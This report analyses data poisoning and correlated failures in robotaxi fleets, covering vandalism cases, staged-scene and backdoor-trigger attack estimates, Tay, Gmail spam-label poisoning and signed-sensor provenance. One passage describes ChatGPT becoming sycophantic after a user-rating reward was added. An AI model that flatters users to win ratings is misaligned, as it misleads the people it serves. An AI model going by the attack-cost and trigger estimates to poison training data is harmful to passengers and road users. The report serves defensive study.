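No public source seems to count all the attacks on robotaxis, so nobody outside the companies can calculate a proper rate per mile. The Denver case gives a rough sense of scale. Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, reports that Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million miles without a driver and add about 4 million a week. At that pace, the whole fleet would drive 48 million miles in 12 weeks, which works out to one egging per 1.6 million miles. The rate in Denver must have been far higher, because only a small part of the fleet drives there.

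For training, the share of recorded time matters more than the rate per mile. If each egging lasted ten minutes and the fleet averaged 15 mph (both invented figures), the eggings took up 5 of the fleet's 3.2 million driving hours, or about 0.00016%. An upload rule might well select clips of a stuck car. If selection multiplied the eggings' share by 500, as in the earlier example of 50 staged clips among 10,000 uploads, that share would rise to about 0.08%. One man with no apparent interest in training could therefore have supplied a noticeable part of a selected dataset. But he would have taught the cars very little that was false, since stopping for a cone or a parked Corolla is correct.

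### Anger and the slow pay-off of poisoning

All these people wanted to affect a particular car or get attention. A traffic cone stops a car immediately, and a burning car makes the news. Poisoned training data might have no visible effect for months, and even then nobody would know it was a protest. Anger at robotaxis is common and may grow as the services expand, but it is a poor predictor of poisoning because angry people can get quicker results by blocking or damaging a car.

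Some of the attackers may not have had a considered aim. In July 2026, a man climbed onto a Waymo at a busy junction in East Hollywood, tore parts off it and shouted at the sensor on its roof. According to International Business Times' *Shirtless Man Arrested After Vandalizing Waymo*, neither the police nor Waymo could explain why. Other people have ordinary complaints and take them to the authorities. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports that San Francisco's mayor contacted the state about Waymo cars worsening the holiday traffic.

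A poisoner would more plausibly be someone who benefits from delay and secrecy, such as a competitor, a hostile government, or an investor who has bet that the developer's shares will fall. These attackers are hypothetical, and no public case links any of them to poisoning a fleet's training data.

Former employees are a more concrete worry, since they may have both a grievance and some inside knowledge. In 2020, police in Tempe, Arizona, arrested a man on suspicion of deliberately crashing his car into a Waymo van. Waymo described him as a disgruntled former driver, according to the radio station KNAU. KSL reports that he had already faced misdemeanour charges over similar conduct in November 2019, and that police in nearby Chandler had documented at least 21 cases involving Waymo vehicles in two years. In one, a man waved a gun at a van, and in six others, police said, a Jeep forced vans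 off the road.

A safety driver in a test vehicle can take over from the software, so this man may once have been able to supply false corrections. Neither report suggests that he did. The allegation against him concerns a collision after he had left, when he could affect only the scene in front of the van.

### Could hostile crowds teach a car to fear people?

In 2025, Selika Josiah Talbott, a former federal adviser on transport, said, "We're teaching artificial intelligence that people are dangerous." She was responding to a video from San Francisco's Marina District, which the television reporter Frances Wang described in *Waymos stalled, confused in San Francisco*. Shortly before two in the morning, a crowd had surrounded an empty Waymo. Several men climbed on it, and at one point three of the company's cars were stalled.

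As evidence, she said the car hesitated after a police officer had cleared a path for it. But the car could have hesitated without having learned anything from the crowd, because people were still close by and Waymo's software already keeps a car still when somebody is too near. The car could only have learned from the crowd through a later update, and there is no public evidence that Waymo trained on this recording.

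Still, her worry could come true without anyone intending it. One way is through the selection of clips. Suppose that cars meet 6,000 peaceful crowds and 60 hostile ones, and that the upload rules keep all the hostile ones but only 40 of the peaceful ones, because a car that passes through a crowd without trouble isn't interesting. Hostile crowds were 1% of the crowds that the cars met, but they are 60% of the crowds in the training data. A policy that copies the recorded actions would then see far too many examples in which the right response to a group of people is to stop and stay stopped. (These numbers are invented.)

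A model that predicts what pedestrians will do next could pick up the same bias, because the people in these recordings walked up to a stationary car and climbed on it. The model might then predict such behaviour from people waiting at a crossing, causing the car to give way to them for longer than it should.

With reinforcement learning, the effect would depend on what the developer counts as success. If a blocked journey counts as a failure, the critic network could lower its estimates for everything the car did before it met the crowd, including turning into a busy street. The policy might then avoid such streets at night. A developer could also overcorrect the other way. After an attack on a car with passengers inside, the developer might naturally reward the car for getting away, but a policy trained too strongly on that reward might set off while harmless people were still close to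 the car.

All of this would be accidental, so under NIST's definition none of it would be data poisoning. It would also be easier to prevent than an attack, because the developer can add recordings of peaceful crowds and nobody is trying to get around the correction. But like a staged scene, the crowd's behaviour supplies real, correctly labelled events that occur together more often in the training data than in ordinary life.

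### Chatbots, a spam filter and user ratings

Deliberate attempts to corrupt systems that learn from the public are better documented outside transport. Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot designed to learn from its conversations, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within a day it was posting racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the company's research head, Peter Lee, blamed a coordinated attack that had exploited a vulnerability, but he didn't say what the vulnerability was.

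Microsoft's chatbot Tay is probably the most famous example of data poisoning, yet it isn't clear how much of the damage came from learning. Users discovered that Tay would repeat a message if they told it to, and some of its worst posts were produced this way. Making a chatbot repeat an insult doesn't change its parameters, so it is closer to an evasion attack than to poisoning. Microsoft has never published enough detail to show which of the other posts, if any, came from retraining. The attackers hardly needed to know, because they could type something, read the reply and try again.

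Attempts to mislead Gmail's spam filter fit the definition much better. The filter learns partly from users marking messages as spam or not spam. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that advanced groups of spammers regularly report huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam". He counted at least four large, malicious attempts to skew the filter between late November 2017 and early 2018.

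These spammers were trying to change a model by supplying false labels, and they had an obvious financial motive. They could measure their progress by opening a Gmail account and checking whether a test message reached the inbox. They didn't need to know how the filter worked, only that it used clicks on the button. Bursztein does not report how quickly Google noticed each attempt or how far any of them succeeded, so the account is strong evidence that people will try to poison a system in regular use, but much weaker evidence about the damage they can do.

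Researchers at Meta have studied how to keep learning from the public when some users are malicious. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu, Boureau and colleagues (2022) tested how a chatbot learns to recognise offensive language from a mix of "helpers" and "trolls", where the trolls give wrong labels in various patterns. They compared methods that judge each label separately with methods that judge each user by all their contributions. Judging users generally worked best, because trolls tend to mislead repeatedly while honest users make only occasional mistakes. They got similar results with conversations from a chatbot in public use.

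A robot fleet could apply this to operators and a car fleet to drivers, since their corrections and labels come from known accounts. It works less well against bystanders. Someone who stages scenes in front of many cars has no account, and the rest of each car's recordings are unmanipulated. The developer would have to recognise the person or prop across recordings, which is harder and raises privacy problems.

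In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and ChatGPT began to flatter users and agree with them too readily, though no one had attacked it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, so their ratings, though sincere, rewarded flattery. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, had decided by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

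| System | What the public supplied | Deliberate attack? | Did retraining carry the fault? | How soon the developer noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Messages | Yes, according to Microsoft | Unclear, and partly just echoes | Within a day |
| Gmail's filter, 2017–18 | "Not spam" reports | Yes | This was the aim, but the effect is not public | Not public |
| Meta's research, 2022 | Conversations and labels | Yes, by trolls, many of them simulated | Yes, in experiments | Not applicable |
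| GPT-4o, 2025 | Ratings of answers | No | Yes | About two days after the full release |

Microsoft and OpenAI noticed quickly because the fault appeared in ordinary conversations, where millions of people could see it and complain. A backdoor in a driving policy would not appear until a car encountered its trigger. Even a general change in driving, such as slightly longer waits near pedestrians, might look like normal caution to a passenger who sees only one journey. These quick discoveries are therefore a poor guide to how long a fleet's developer would take to detect poisoning.

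### The price of a false report and of a street scene

A spammer can use software to click a button thousands of times from anywhere, but a person who stages scenes for cars has to be on the right street with the right props, and can affect only the cars that pass. The Denver man managed about 30 incidents in 12 weeks. The fastest pace in these reports comes from San Francisco, where prosecutors charged a man in 2024 with vandalising Waymo cars on 17 occasions in three days. He pleaded not guilty.

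These two paces allow an estimate of how long a campaign would take. An attacker would have to stage 50,000 scenes to place 250 clips if one in 200 survives selection, as calculated earlier, but only 500 if half do. Both survival rates are invented, and the 250 figure comes from text models, so it may be far too high or too low for cars.

| Pace | 500 scenes | 50,000 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Denver, 30 in 12 weeks | about 4 years | about 380 years |
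| San Francisco, 17 in 3 days | about 3 months | about 24 years |

The result depends mostly on the survival rate, which an outsider doesn't know. Using a fixed prop, such as a false sign or a billboard, would also change the result a great deal, because the attacker wouldn't have to be there. If 40 fleet cars pass the prop each hour, as in the earlier map example, 50,000 will have passed it in about 52 days. But deduplication or a limit per place would remove nearly all of those recordings.

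The cars also record whoever stages the scene. In the San Francisco case, cameras on the Waymo vehicles captured all 17 incidents, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's Office. CBS News' *Man charged with vandalizing 17 Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco's Tenderloin* reports that the same man was also accused of slashing tyres on a convoy of three Waymo cars. In Denver, the police had photographs and video of the suspect and had identified his car. Poisoners can't cover the cameras, as a vandal might, because they want the developer to use the same recording that could identify them.

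Even so, filming doesn't always stop people. CBS News' *Man charged with vandalizing multiple Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco* describes a man whom prosecutors accused in August 2025 of four attacks while he was on bail or awaiting trial in other cases. One of those earlier cases also involved a damaged Waymo. In the first attack, on 4 July, he allegedly dived onto a car's bonnet and put a cone over its sensors. In the last, he allegedly stamped in the windscreen of a car with a passenger inside.

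The threat of prosecution might deter a careful poisoner even less. Denver prosecutors at first declined to charge a man who had trapped and egged about 30 cars, because they saw no damage. Placing a picture beside a traffic light, or having two friends drive in an agreed pattern, would look much less like a crime. Waymo's staff would also have less reason to look at the recording and call the police, as they have done over passengers' behaviour.

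The Gmail case is a closer precedent for fleet data that people enter on a screen. An owner who picks a false reason for a takeover, or a paid operator who marks a failed grasp as a success, is acting much like a spammer who presses "not spam". The software-made vehicles on Waze are also similar, and one server could produce thousands of them. Each false report takes little effort. However, car owners need a real car for every account, and an operator's employer knows who they are, so neither is as anonymous as a spammer.

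### Looking for a confirmed case

Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, surveyed attacks on the AI in self-driving vehicles and found no reported poisoning incidents in the media or earlier research. No confirmed case involving a vehicle or robot fleet appears to have become public since. The 2025 and 2026 attacks on robotaxis don't count as poisoning, because nobody has shown that they changed a model or were meant to.

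The survey also grades published attacks by how close they came to real traffic. Level I attacks target the same kind of AI on an unrelated task, such as recognising faces, and level II attacks target a task relevant to driving. Level III adds a test on a vehicle or similar equipment, and level IV is a reported weakness in a car on the road. Of the seven poisoning studies in the survey's selection, six reach level II and one, on lane detection, reaches level III because its team used a small test vehicle.

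Fernández Llorca and colleagues suggest that there are few poisoning studies partly because it is hard to influence a model that is still changing as it trains. They also think a model that performs worse overall is unlikely to reach customers, since the developer would notice. They are more worried about backdoors, which are easier to overlook.

That makes the lack of recorded attempts harder to interpret. A failed attempt would probably leave no public trace, because the developer would discard the clips without knowing they were staged. A successful backdoor might cause a few accidents that looked like ordinary mistakes. The survey notes that people generally assume that real failures of vision systems are innocent, which is usually sensible. Crash investigators may also need the manufacturer's help to obtain and read a car's data, and many have no training in automated systems. Even with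 that data, they would see what the policy did but not which training clips taught it to do that.

The lack of known cases is better evidence against frequent, crude attacks than against rare, patient ones. If people regularly tried to ruin a fleet's driving through its data, as spammers try to ruin Gmail's filter, developers would probably have noticed, and at least one would probably have mentioned it. Developers have little incentive to publish such things, but Google did disclose the attacks on its filter. A rare and patient attacker could remain undiscovered for much longer. To confirm a case, someone would have to trace a fault to particular recordings and show that a person had arranged them to cause it, unless the attacker confessed or left a plan behind.

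## Why one bad update affects many machines at once

A rare attack can still do great harm if one release spreads its effect to thousands of machines. This would be a correlated failure, in which many machines fail in the same way because they share a cause. The cause can be the policy itself, an event such as a flood, or the remote staff and data links that the machines all depend on. Data poisoning works through the policy, but a flood or an overloaded support desk can make a small policy fault much worse.

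### The same average, a different worst day

Suppose a company runs 4,000 vehicles, and each has a 0.001 probability of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, an average of four vehicles fail each day, and ten or more fail on roughly one day in 120. The chance that 100 or more fail on the same day is about 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, so the company doesn't need to plan for it.

Now suppose that one shared fault has a 0.001 probability each day of disabling all 4,000 vehicles, and nothing else goes wrong. The average is still four failures a day, but the whole fleet fails together about once every 1,000 days and no vehicle fails on the other days.

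Most real fleets would fall somewhere between these extremes. The usual measure of how far the daily number strays from its average is

standard deviation = √( n · p · (1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1) · ρ] )

Here n is the number of vehicles, p is each one's probability of failing, and ρ is the correlation between any two vehicles' failures, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always together). For this fleet, the standard deviation is 2 vehicles when ρ is 0 and 126 when ρ is 1. It is 13 even when ρ is 0.01, because the slight correlation between each pair of vehicles adds up across a fleet of 4,000.

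The average number of stalled cars understates the danger because the harm grows faster than the number of cars that stall together. If recovery crews can move one car every three minutes (an invented rate), N cars that stall at once block the road for N(N + 1)/40 vehicle-hours in total. Over 1,000 days, independent failures would cause about 600 vehicle-hours of blockage, even if each day's failures all happened at the same moment. A single failure of the whole fleet would cause about 400,000 vehicle-hours, and ambulances would have to get past stalled cars for the more than eight days that crews would need to move them all.

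### A fault in every car, and a flood in one street

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and estimated that 100% of them had the defect, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The estimate means that every car had the faulty system, though not every car would necessarily drive into every flood, and the form lists only one incident. Waymo left the field for the cause empty, so the form does not show whether training data played any part.

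An earlier recall comes closer to a single bad update. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* lists the affected software as every version from Waymo's 20 August 2025 release up to but not including its 5 November release. On 22 September, 33 days after the first affected release, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. A fault can be present in a whole fleet for weeks and appear only when a car encounters a situation that triggers it.

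These cases are good evidence that a shared system can give thousands of cars the same weakness, though they were not attacks. They also show why such a weakness need not cause thousands of failures at once. A flood or a school bus affects only the cars near it, and most of the fleet is somewhere else.

### The San Francisco power cut

A substation fire on 20 December 2025 cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo (2026) told the state's utilities commission in a filing that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops had ordinary causes such as congestion, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 instances.

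Waymo's cars treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car first asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the fleet crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals on the day of the power outage. The outage began around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume, answers slowed down, and some cars stayed stopped at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

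This timing helps separate the policy's role from the support staff's. The cars had the same policy all afternoon, and it worked during the power cut while staff answered promptly. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called the jam an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. But the cars' behaviour created the demand for those answers. A Waymo product director, quoted in The Voice of San Francisco, named the system's "cautious approach" to unlit signals as part of the problem, and Waymo says the confirmation rules dated from its early deployment, when the fleet was smaller. Night was also falling at 5 p.m., which may have made the cars less certain, though Waymo doesn't mention it.

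A queue can grow quickly even when demand is only slightly too high. Suppose the assistants can answer 20 requests a minute. They keep up when 19 arrive each minute, but at 22 the backlog grows by two a minute. After 55 minutes, 110 cars are waiting, and a new request takes more than five minutes to reach the front. These numbers are invented because Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote operators it has per car.

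Soon after the event, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who writes about automated driving, speculated about other possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He suggested that lost mobile connections could have cut the cars off from their assistants, or that the software for sorting requests could have made the delays worse. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam requires moving particular cars first, which is hard for a system that treats each car separately.

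*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and that others got in the way of firefighters at two fires. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. They were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day, most of which had nothing to do with robotaxis. The agency admits that the harm done by the cars is difficult to separate from the harm done by the power cut.

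A failure in shared support systems may also have caused a traffic jam in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, when at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in the road. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reports that police blamed a "system failure". A column in 凤凰网, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says the cars lost contact with their cloud platform and stopped where they were, as programmed, but this is not an official finding. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts the city's fleet at more than 1,000 cars, so the known failures affected only part of it.

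### What a backdoor adds

An accidental fault appears whenever a machine happens to meet the conditions for it, but someone who has planted a backdoor may be able to choose the time and place. Suppose a city has an emergency on one day in 100. A shared fault that occurs at random once in 1,000 days would coincide with an emergency about once in 100,000 days, or 274 years, whereas an attacker could wait for an emergency and then trigger the fault. Accidental faults aren't always independent of emergencies, though. In San Francisco, the same fire caused both the emergency and the jam.

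A developer can estimate the rate of ordinary failures from millions of miles of driving, but not the risk from a backdoor whose trigger has never appeared.

Each machine must still encounter the cue. If 40 fleet cars an hour pass a prop at one junction, as in the earlier map example, at most 320 of the 4,000 will pass it in eight hours, and some may not react. The first few stalled cars might also block the street and keep the rest away. A backdoor with a local trigger is therefore more like the flood than a fleet-wide failure. It could still do serious harm if the junction was on an ambulance route.

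A cue that appears all over a city at once, such as unlit traffic lights, would affect many more cars. But an attacker usually can't produce such a cue on demand, and unmanipulated recordings of it would weaken the false lesson.

### A shared policy also shares its repairs

On the day of the April flood incident, Waymo restricted where and when all 3,791 vehicles could drive. It used weather-based controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that might flood. Teaching the same restrictions to as many human drivers would take far longer, and some would ignore them.

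In response to the power cut, Waymo added a message that tells its cars a region is blacked out, and an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about unlit signals. In *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026), a Waymo director says that with this message the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at unlit lights. This should reduce the load on remote assistance, but the message is another input the fleet shares, so one sent by mistake would affect every car in the region.

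The restrictions Waymo quickly introduced in April were an interim remedy, and it was still developing the final one when it filed the form. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that on 20 May a storm in Atlanta flooded streets before the weather service had issued a warning and before Waymo's own triggers took effect. One empty car needed recovery, and AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes a passenger whose car got stuck three times in one trip. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded streets* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its San Francisco service in November after several cars got stuck on flooded streets.

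Poisoning would make a same-day repair harder. When a car drives into deep water, the problem is obvious, and the developer can restrict driving in heavy rain without knowing why the policy failed. It is much harder to tell what to restrict when a car brakes behind an unusual trailer. The developer could return the whole fleet to an earlier version, but this would help only if that version predates the poison.

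### Several policies, one set of data

A developer could limit correlated failure by running different policies in different parts of the fleet. Suppose each of four policies runs on 1,000 of the 4,000 vehicles and has its own fault, which occurs with a probability of 0.001 a day. The table compares this with the earlier cases, using the same recovery rate.

| Fleet of 4,000 | Average failures a day | Large failures | Blocked vehicle-hours in 1,000 days |
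|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 4 | Practically never | About 600 |
| One policy with one shared fault | 4 | 4,000 cars once in 1,000 days | About 400,000 |
| Four policies with separate faults | 4 | 1,000 cars once in 250 days | About 100,000 |
| Four policies, half the faults in common | 4 | 4,000 cars once in 2,000 days, and 1,000 once in 500 days | About 250,000 |

Running four policies makes large failures more frequent but smaller, and cuts the blocked time to a quarter. Much of that benefit disappears if half the faults are common to all four, which is likely if the policies learned from the same recordings. In the cone experiment by Han and colleagues, the same 20 edited photographs misled four different kinds of lane detector. Zhi and colleagues found that poison tuned closely to one model may transfer less well to others. Waymo's flood recall covered both the fifth and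 sixth generations of its driving system, so changing generations did not remove that fault, although it is unclear from the recall form how much software or data the two share.

Splitting the data as well would make the policies more independent, but each would learn from less data. If a policy in the earlier trailer example received only a quarter of the 200 honest passes but all ten poisoned clips, the poisoner's share of its data would rise from about 5% to 10/60, or 17%. The attack would be more likely to work, but it would affect only 1,000 cars.

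The developer also has to train, test and repair every policy separately. A fix for one may not work for the others, and testers have to check all four for any newly found fault. For a small company, four poorly tested policies could easily be more dangerous than one well-tested policy.

### Local limits and independent controllers

Limiting the number of cars in a district works even when nobody knows what the fault is. If the limit is 100, a failure of the whole fleet leaves at most 100 stalled cars there, but the limit also means longer waits for passengers. Orders to avoid a particular place are more precise but need a working link to the fleet. During the power cut, the city sent robotaxi companies two messages to keep away from a fire in Chinatown, but a Waymo still blocked a fire crew, and sixteen minutes after the second message a dispatcher was on hold with the company.

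An independent safety controller is a separate, usually simpler system that can overrule the policy, for example by braking for an obstacle. It could stop a car if a backdoor in the policy made the car accelerate towards a pedestrian. In the April flood, the car had already detected the water, so a separate rule to stop when water is detected might have kept it out, but that rule could also stop cars at harmless puddles.

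The cars in San Francisco and Wuhan did harm by standing still, and a controller that can only brake would have left them there. The controller would also need a safe way to move a car out of the lane without help. Smith has argued for years that the industry's definition of a safe fallback state needs a minimum standard. According to the column on the Wuhan failure, a draft Chinese national standard would require cars to handle lost connections by themselves.

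The controller also must not rely on the same data as the policy. If it recognises obstacles with a network trained on the same fleet recordings, one set of poisoned clips could mislead both. A controller based on direct distance measurements would avoid this, but if every car has the same one, a false alarm set off by heavy rain could stop a city's whole fleet.

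## What signed and traceable data can prove

An earlier version of the policy is a safe fallback only if it predates the poison, so the developer needs to know when the harmful recordings arrived and which machines sent them. This requires provenance, a verifiable record of which device made a recording, when, and what happened to it afterwards. The same record can help keep forged recordings out of the training data.

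### From the sensor to the edit log

Suppose a car's front camera records a junction. A chip in the camera or the car first computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the recording changes. The chip then adds a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret private key can compute but anyone with the matching public key can check:

h = H(recording ‖ time ‖ place ‖ software version ‖ counter)

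σ = Sign(h, private key)

The symbol ‖ means the chip joins the items end to end before hashing them, so nobody can later change the time or place without changing h. The developer's server recomputes the hash and uses the car's public key to check the signature σ against it. The counter rises by one with each recording, which lets the server reject a resubmitted copy.

Two further checks verify the device's software. With secure boot, a device runs a program at start-up only after checking its signature. In an iPhone, for example, code built into the security chip checks the chip's operating system. Apple designed this code to block the chip until its next reset if the check fails. With remote attestation, a device sends the server a signed hash of the software it is running, and the server compares the hash with a list of approved versions.

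People and programs then cut, compress and label the recording. For each edit, the server logs who made it, the new file's hash and the hash of the previous log entry, so changing an old entry breaks the link to the next one. But *Traceable World State* (2026), which describes a prototype log for robots, points out that an attacker who can replace the whole log and every outside copy can compute a new chain with no broken links. To detect this, the developer must keep the latest hash somewhere the attacker can't reach. In a fleet, that attacker would probably be an insider, so the data team shouldn't control the outside copy. The prototype assumes that only one program writes to the log, but a fleet's labellers and editing tools would all write to it at once.

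### Where the chain can break

*Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025) explains that in nearly all modern cameras, the link between sensor and processor normally carries pixels without encryption or authentication. Someone with access to the hardware can feed in other video, and the software that later signs it has no way to check where the pixels came from. A car can close this gap with message authentication codes, short tags that the sensor computes for each frame using a secret it shares with the car's computer. If anyone alters a frame on the way, its tag no longer matches.

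In Apple Reference Image, a camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro, the sensor itself signs the pixels immediately after capture (Apple, 2026). Engadget's *Here's how the iPhone 18 Pro's Apple Reference Image tech works* reports that the factory also records which sensor belongs to which phone, so that nobody can remove a genuine sensor and use it elsewhere to pass off fake photos.

An attacker who copies a private key can sign anything. Jang cites the security firm ElcomSoft, which compromised image authentication on Canon and Nikon cameras by extracting signing keys from their firmware. A secure chip reduces this risk by keeping the key inside and outputting only signatures.

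The chip also signs whatever time and place it receives, even if someone has changed the clock or fed the satellite receiver false signals. Apple's phones request a signed timestamp from Apple's server about every 15 minutes and another after taking a photo, so the photo must date from between the two. A car could do the same, but if it had no mobile signal for six hours, the window would be at least six hours long. Position is harder to confirm, although nearby devices could corroborate it, as in the proposed defence for Waze.

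The sensor's signature does not cover a label that somebody adds a week later. The labeller would have to sign the label with their own key, which would show who added it but wouldn't make it correct.

### Five attacks on signed recordings

If the key stayed secret and the camera link was protected, a valid signature proves that this device produced these bytes and nobody has altered them since. It does not prove that the scene was natural or the driver was honest. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) adds that checking signatures can't reveal events that nobody recorded. For a fleet, these would include all the honest, uneventful passes behind the trailer that the upload rules excluded.

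| Case | Result of the check | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| An edited file | Fails, because the hash has changed | An edit by staff with permission to sign new versions, though the log identifies them |
| Replayed video | Fails if someone resends an old file or feeds video into a protected camera link | Video on a screen in front of the lens |
| An invented vehicle | Fails, because it has no registered key | A forgery signed with a stolen key |
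| A staged junction | Passes | The whole attack, with a reliable record of the place and time |
| A malicious takeover | Passes | The whole attack, with a reliable record of the car |

When Apple published its design for signing photos at the sensor, developers pointed out that the camera would correctly sign a photograph of a picture displayed on a screen, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026).

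Most published attacks on driving and robot models used edited files, which puts them in the table's first row. Signing data at capture would let a fleet developer reject files that an outsider had edited. It would not stop attacks that use billboards beside traffic lights or sensible-looking corrections near a chosen object, which have the least experimental evidence. Signing would give only partial protection against a dishonest data supplier, who may control the equipment that signs the recordings.

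### Products on sale and proposals

The best-known standard for signed media comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Its content credentials are signed statements about a file's origin and edits. In October 2023, Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to include them, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) reports that C2PA also certifies products and maintains a public list of trusted signers.

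Content credentials are optional, and screenshots, re-encoding and most upload services remove them. This is less of a problem for a fleet developer than for a newspaper, because the developer controls both the cars and the server and can refuse unsigned files. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) makes a more relevant criticism, that the standard guarantees detection of changes only to certain parts of a file and doesn't ensure that the camera and the checker agree on the time.

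Car cameras have had related features for longer. onsemi (2023) began adding security features to some of its driver-assistance image sensors in 2018. These sensors can prove to the car's computer that they are genuine and tag their video so the computer can detect tampering. MIPI Alliance's *MIPI Camera Security Framework* now offers a common standard for securing the connection between camera and computer. Sony Semiconductor Solutions (2025) announced a car sensor with optional authentication and tamper detection, and planned to ship samples in November 2025. OmniVision planned mass production of a sensor that supports the MIPI standard for the last quarter of 2026. These details come from the manufacturers' own announcements, which don't show how many cars use the features.

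The MIPI framework protects the video only as far as the car's computer. The developer's server can't rely on the framework's tags, because the car's computer has the shared secret and could have made the tags itself. The car would have to sign the data before uploading it.

In Jang's proposed design for this, an isolated part of the processor checks the camera's data and signs the finished file. *Proof of Authenticity of General IoT Information with Tamper-Evident Sensors and Blockchain* (2025) proposes sensors that sign each reading and send evidence of it to a blockchain, a shared ledger. The sensors must reveal physical tampering, since a compromised sensor could sign false readings. No fleet developer appears to have said publicly that it trains only on recordings signed at the sensor.

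### Computation, bandwidth and keys

The signature takes up almost no space. Apple's sensor uses ECDSA P-256 signatures, according to *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026). Each takes up about 64 bytes, while one of Tesla's clips takes up several megabytes.

Protecting every pixel requires much more work. Sony's sensor has about 8.3 million pixels and can send 45 frames a second, or 375 million pixels a second. At an assumed 12 bits per pixel, the security hardware would have to process about 560 megabytes a second from one camera. Hawkes and Wietfeldt (2025), in *New Camera Security Framework Addresses Security Requirements*, name bandwidth, power and heat as the main constraints but give no measurements of them. The MIPI framework lets a designer send one tag per frame, which uses less bandwidth, or protect only part of each image, which also reduces computation but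 leaves the rest open to tampering.

Compression is another problem, because a signature on raw pixels no longer matches once the car has compressed them. Apple avoids this for single photographs by having the phone upload the raw pixels to a cloud service, which checks the sensor's signature before producing the finished picture. At the rate above, though, half a minute of raw video from one camera is about 17 gigabytes, thousands of times the size of a Tesla clip. A car fleet would more likely use a secure chip in each car to check the camera's tags, compress the video and sign the result, and the developer would then have to trust the software on that chip.

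Keys need to be managed for as long as the cars are in use. If each of Tesla's 1.3 million cars had eight cameras, each with its own key, there would be 10.4 million keys to manage. A workshop that replaced a damaged camera would have to register the new one, or the server would reject the car's genuine recordings.

The developer must also be able to revoke a stolen key. Apple can revoke a single photo or every photo from one sensor, according to the announcement quoted in *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026). Revoking everything a fleet car ever signed would discard its genuine recordings from before the theft. To keep those, the developer needs timestamps from the server, because a thief with the key could put any date on a forgery.

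### From a fault back to its recordings

Even when a malicious takeover passes the signature check, investigators can later use the signature to trace it to the car. This requires dataset lineage, a record of which recordings, labels, map versions and selection rules went into each version of the model. The developer also needs checkpoints, saved copies of the model's parameters from different points in training.

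In an invented example, cars begin to brake for no reason behind the unusual trailer in October, and the developer traces ten of the 12 takeovers there to one car. That car supplied 300 clips, the first of which entered training in March. The developer can load the February checkpoint and repeat the later training without them. If the needless braking disappears, and repeated runs that include the clips still produce it, the developer has good evidence that the clips caused it, but not that the driver meant any harm.

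Lineage can't help until somebody notices the fault and connects it with the trailer. The developer then has to choose what to exclude. Removing one car's clips makes sense if its driver staged the scenes, but scenes staged by a bystander could appear in clips from hundreds of cars whose drivers weren't involved. The developer might then have to exclude every clip from a place and a range of dates, which would also remove genuine roadworks and near misses.

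The suspect data may include more than the original clips, because a poisoned model might have labelled other recordings automatically, and a fleet that runs a poisoned policy records its own altered behaviour. In a loop as fast as the one in the 16-robot experiment, this could affect nearly everything the robots recorded after the first bad update. Each item would therefore need a record of which model version controlled the robot or produced the label.

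### Removing a lesson without retraining

Deleting a clip from storage doesn't change the parameters of a model that has already trained on it. A developer could try to calculate how much the clip changed the parameters and reverse that change, but later training steps depended on the changed values.

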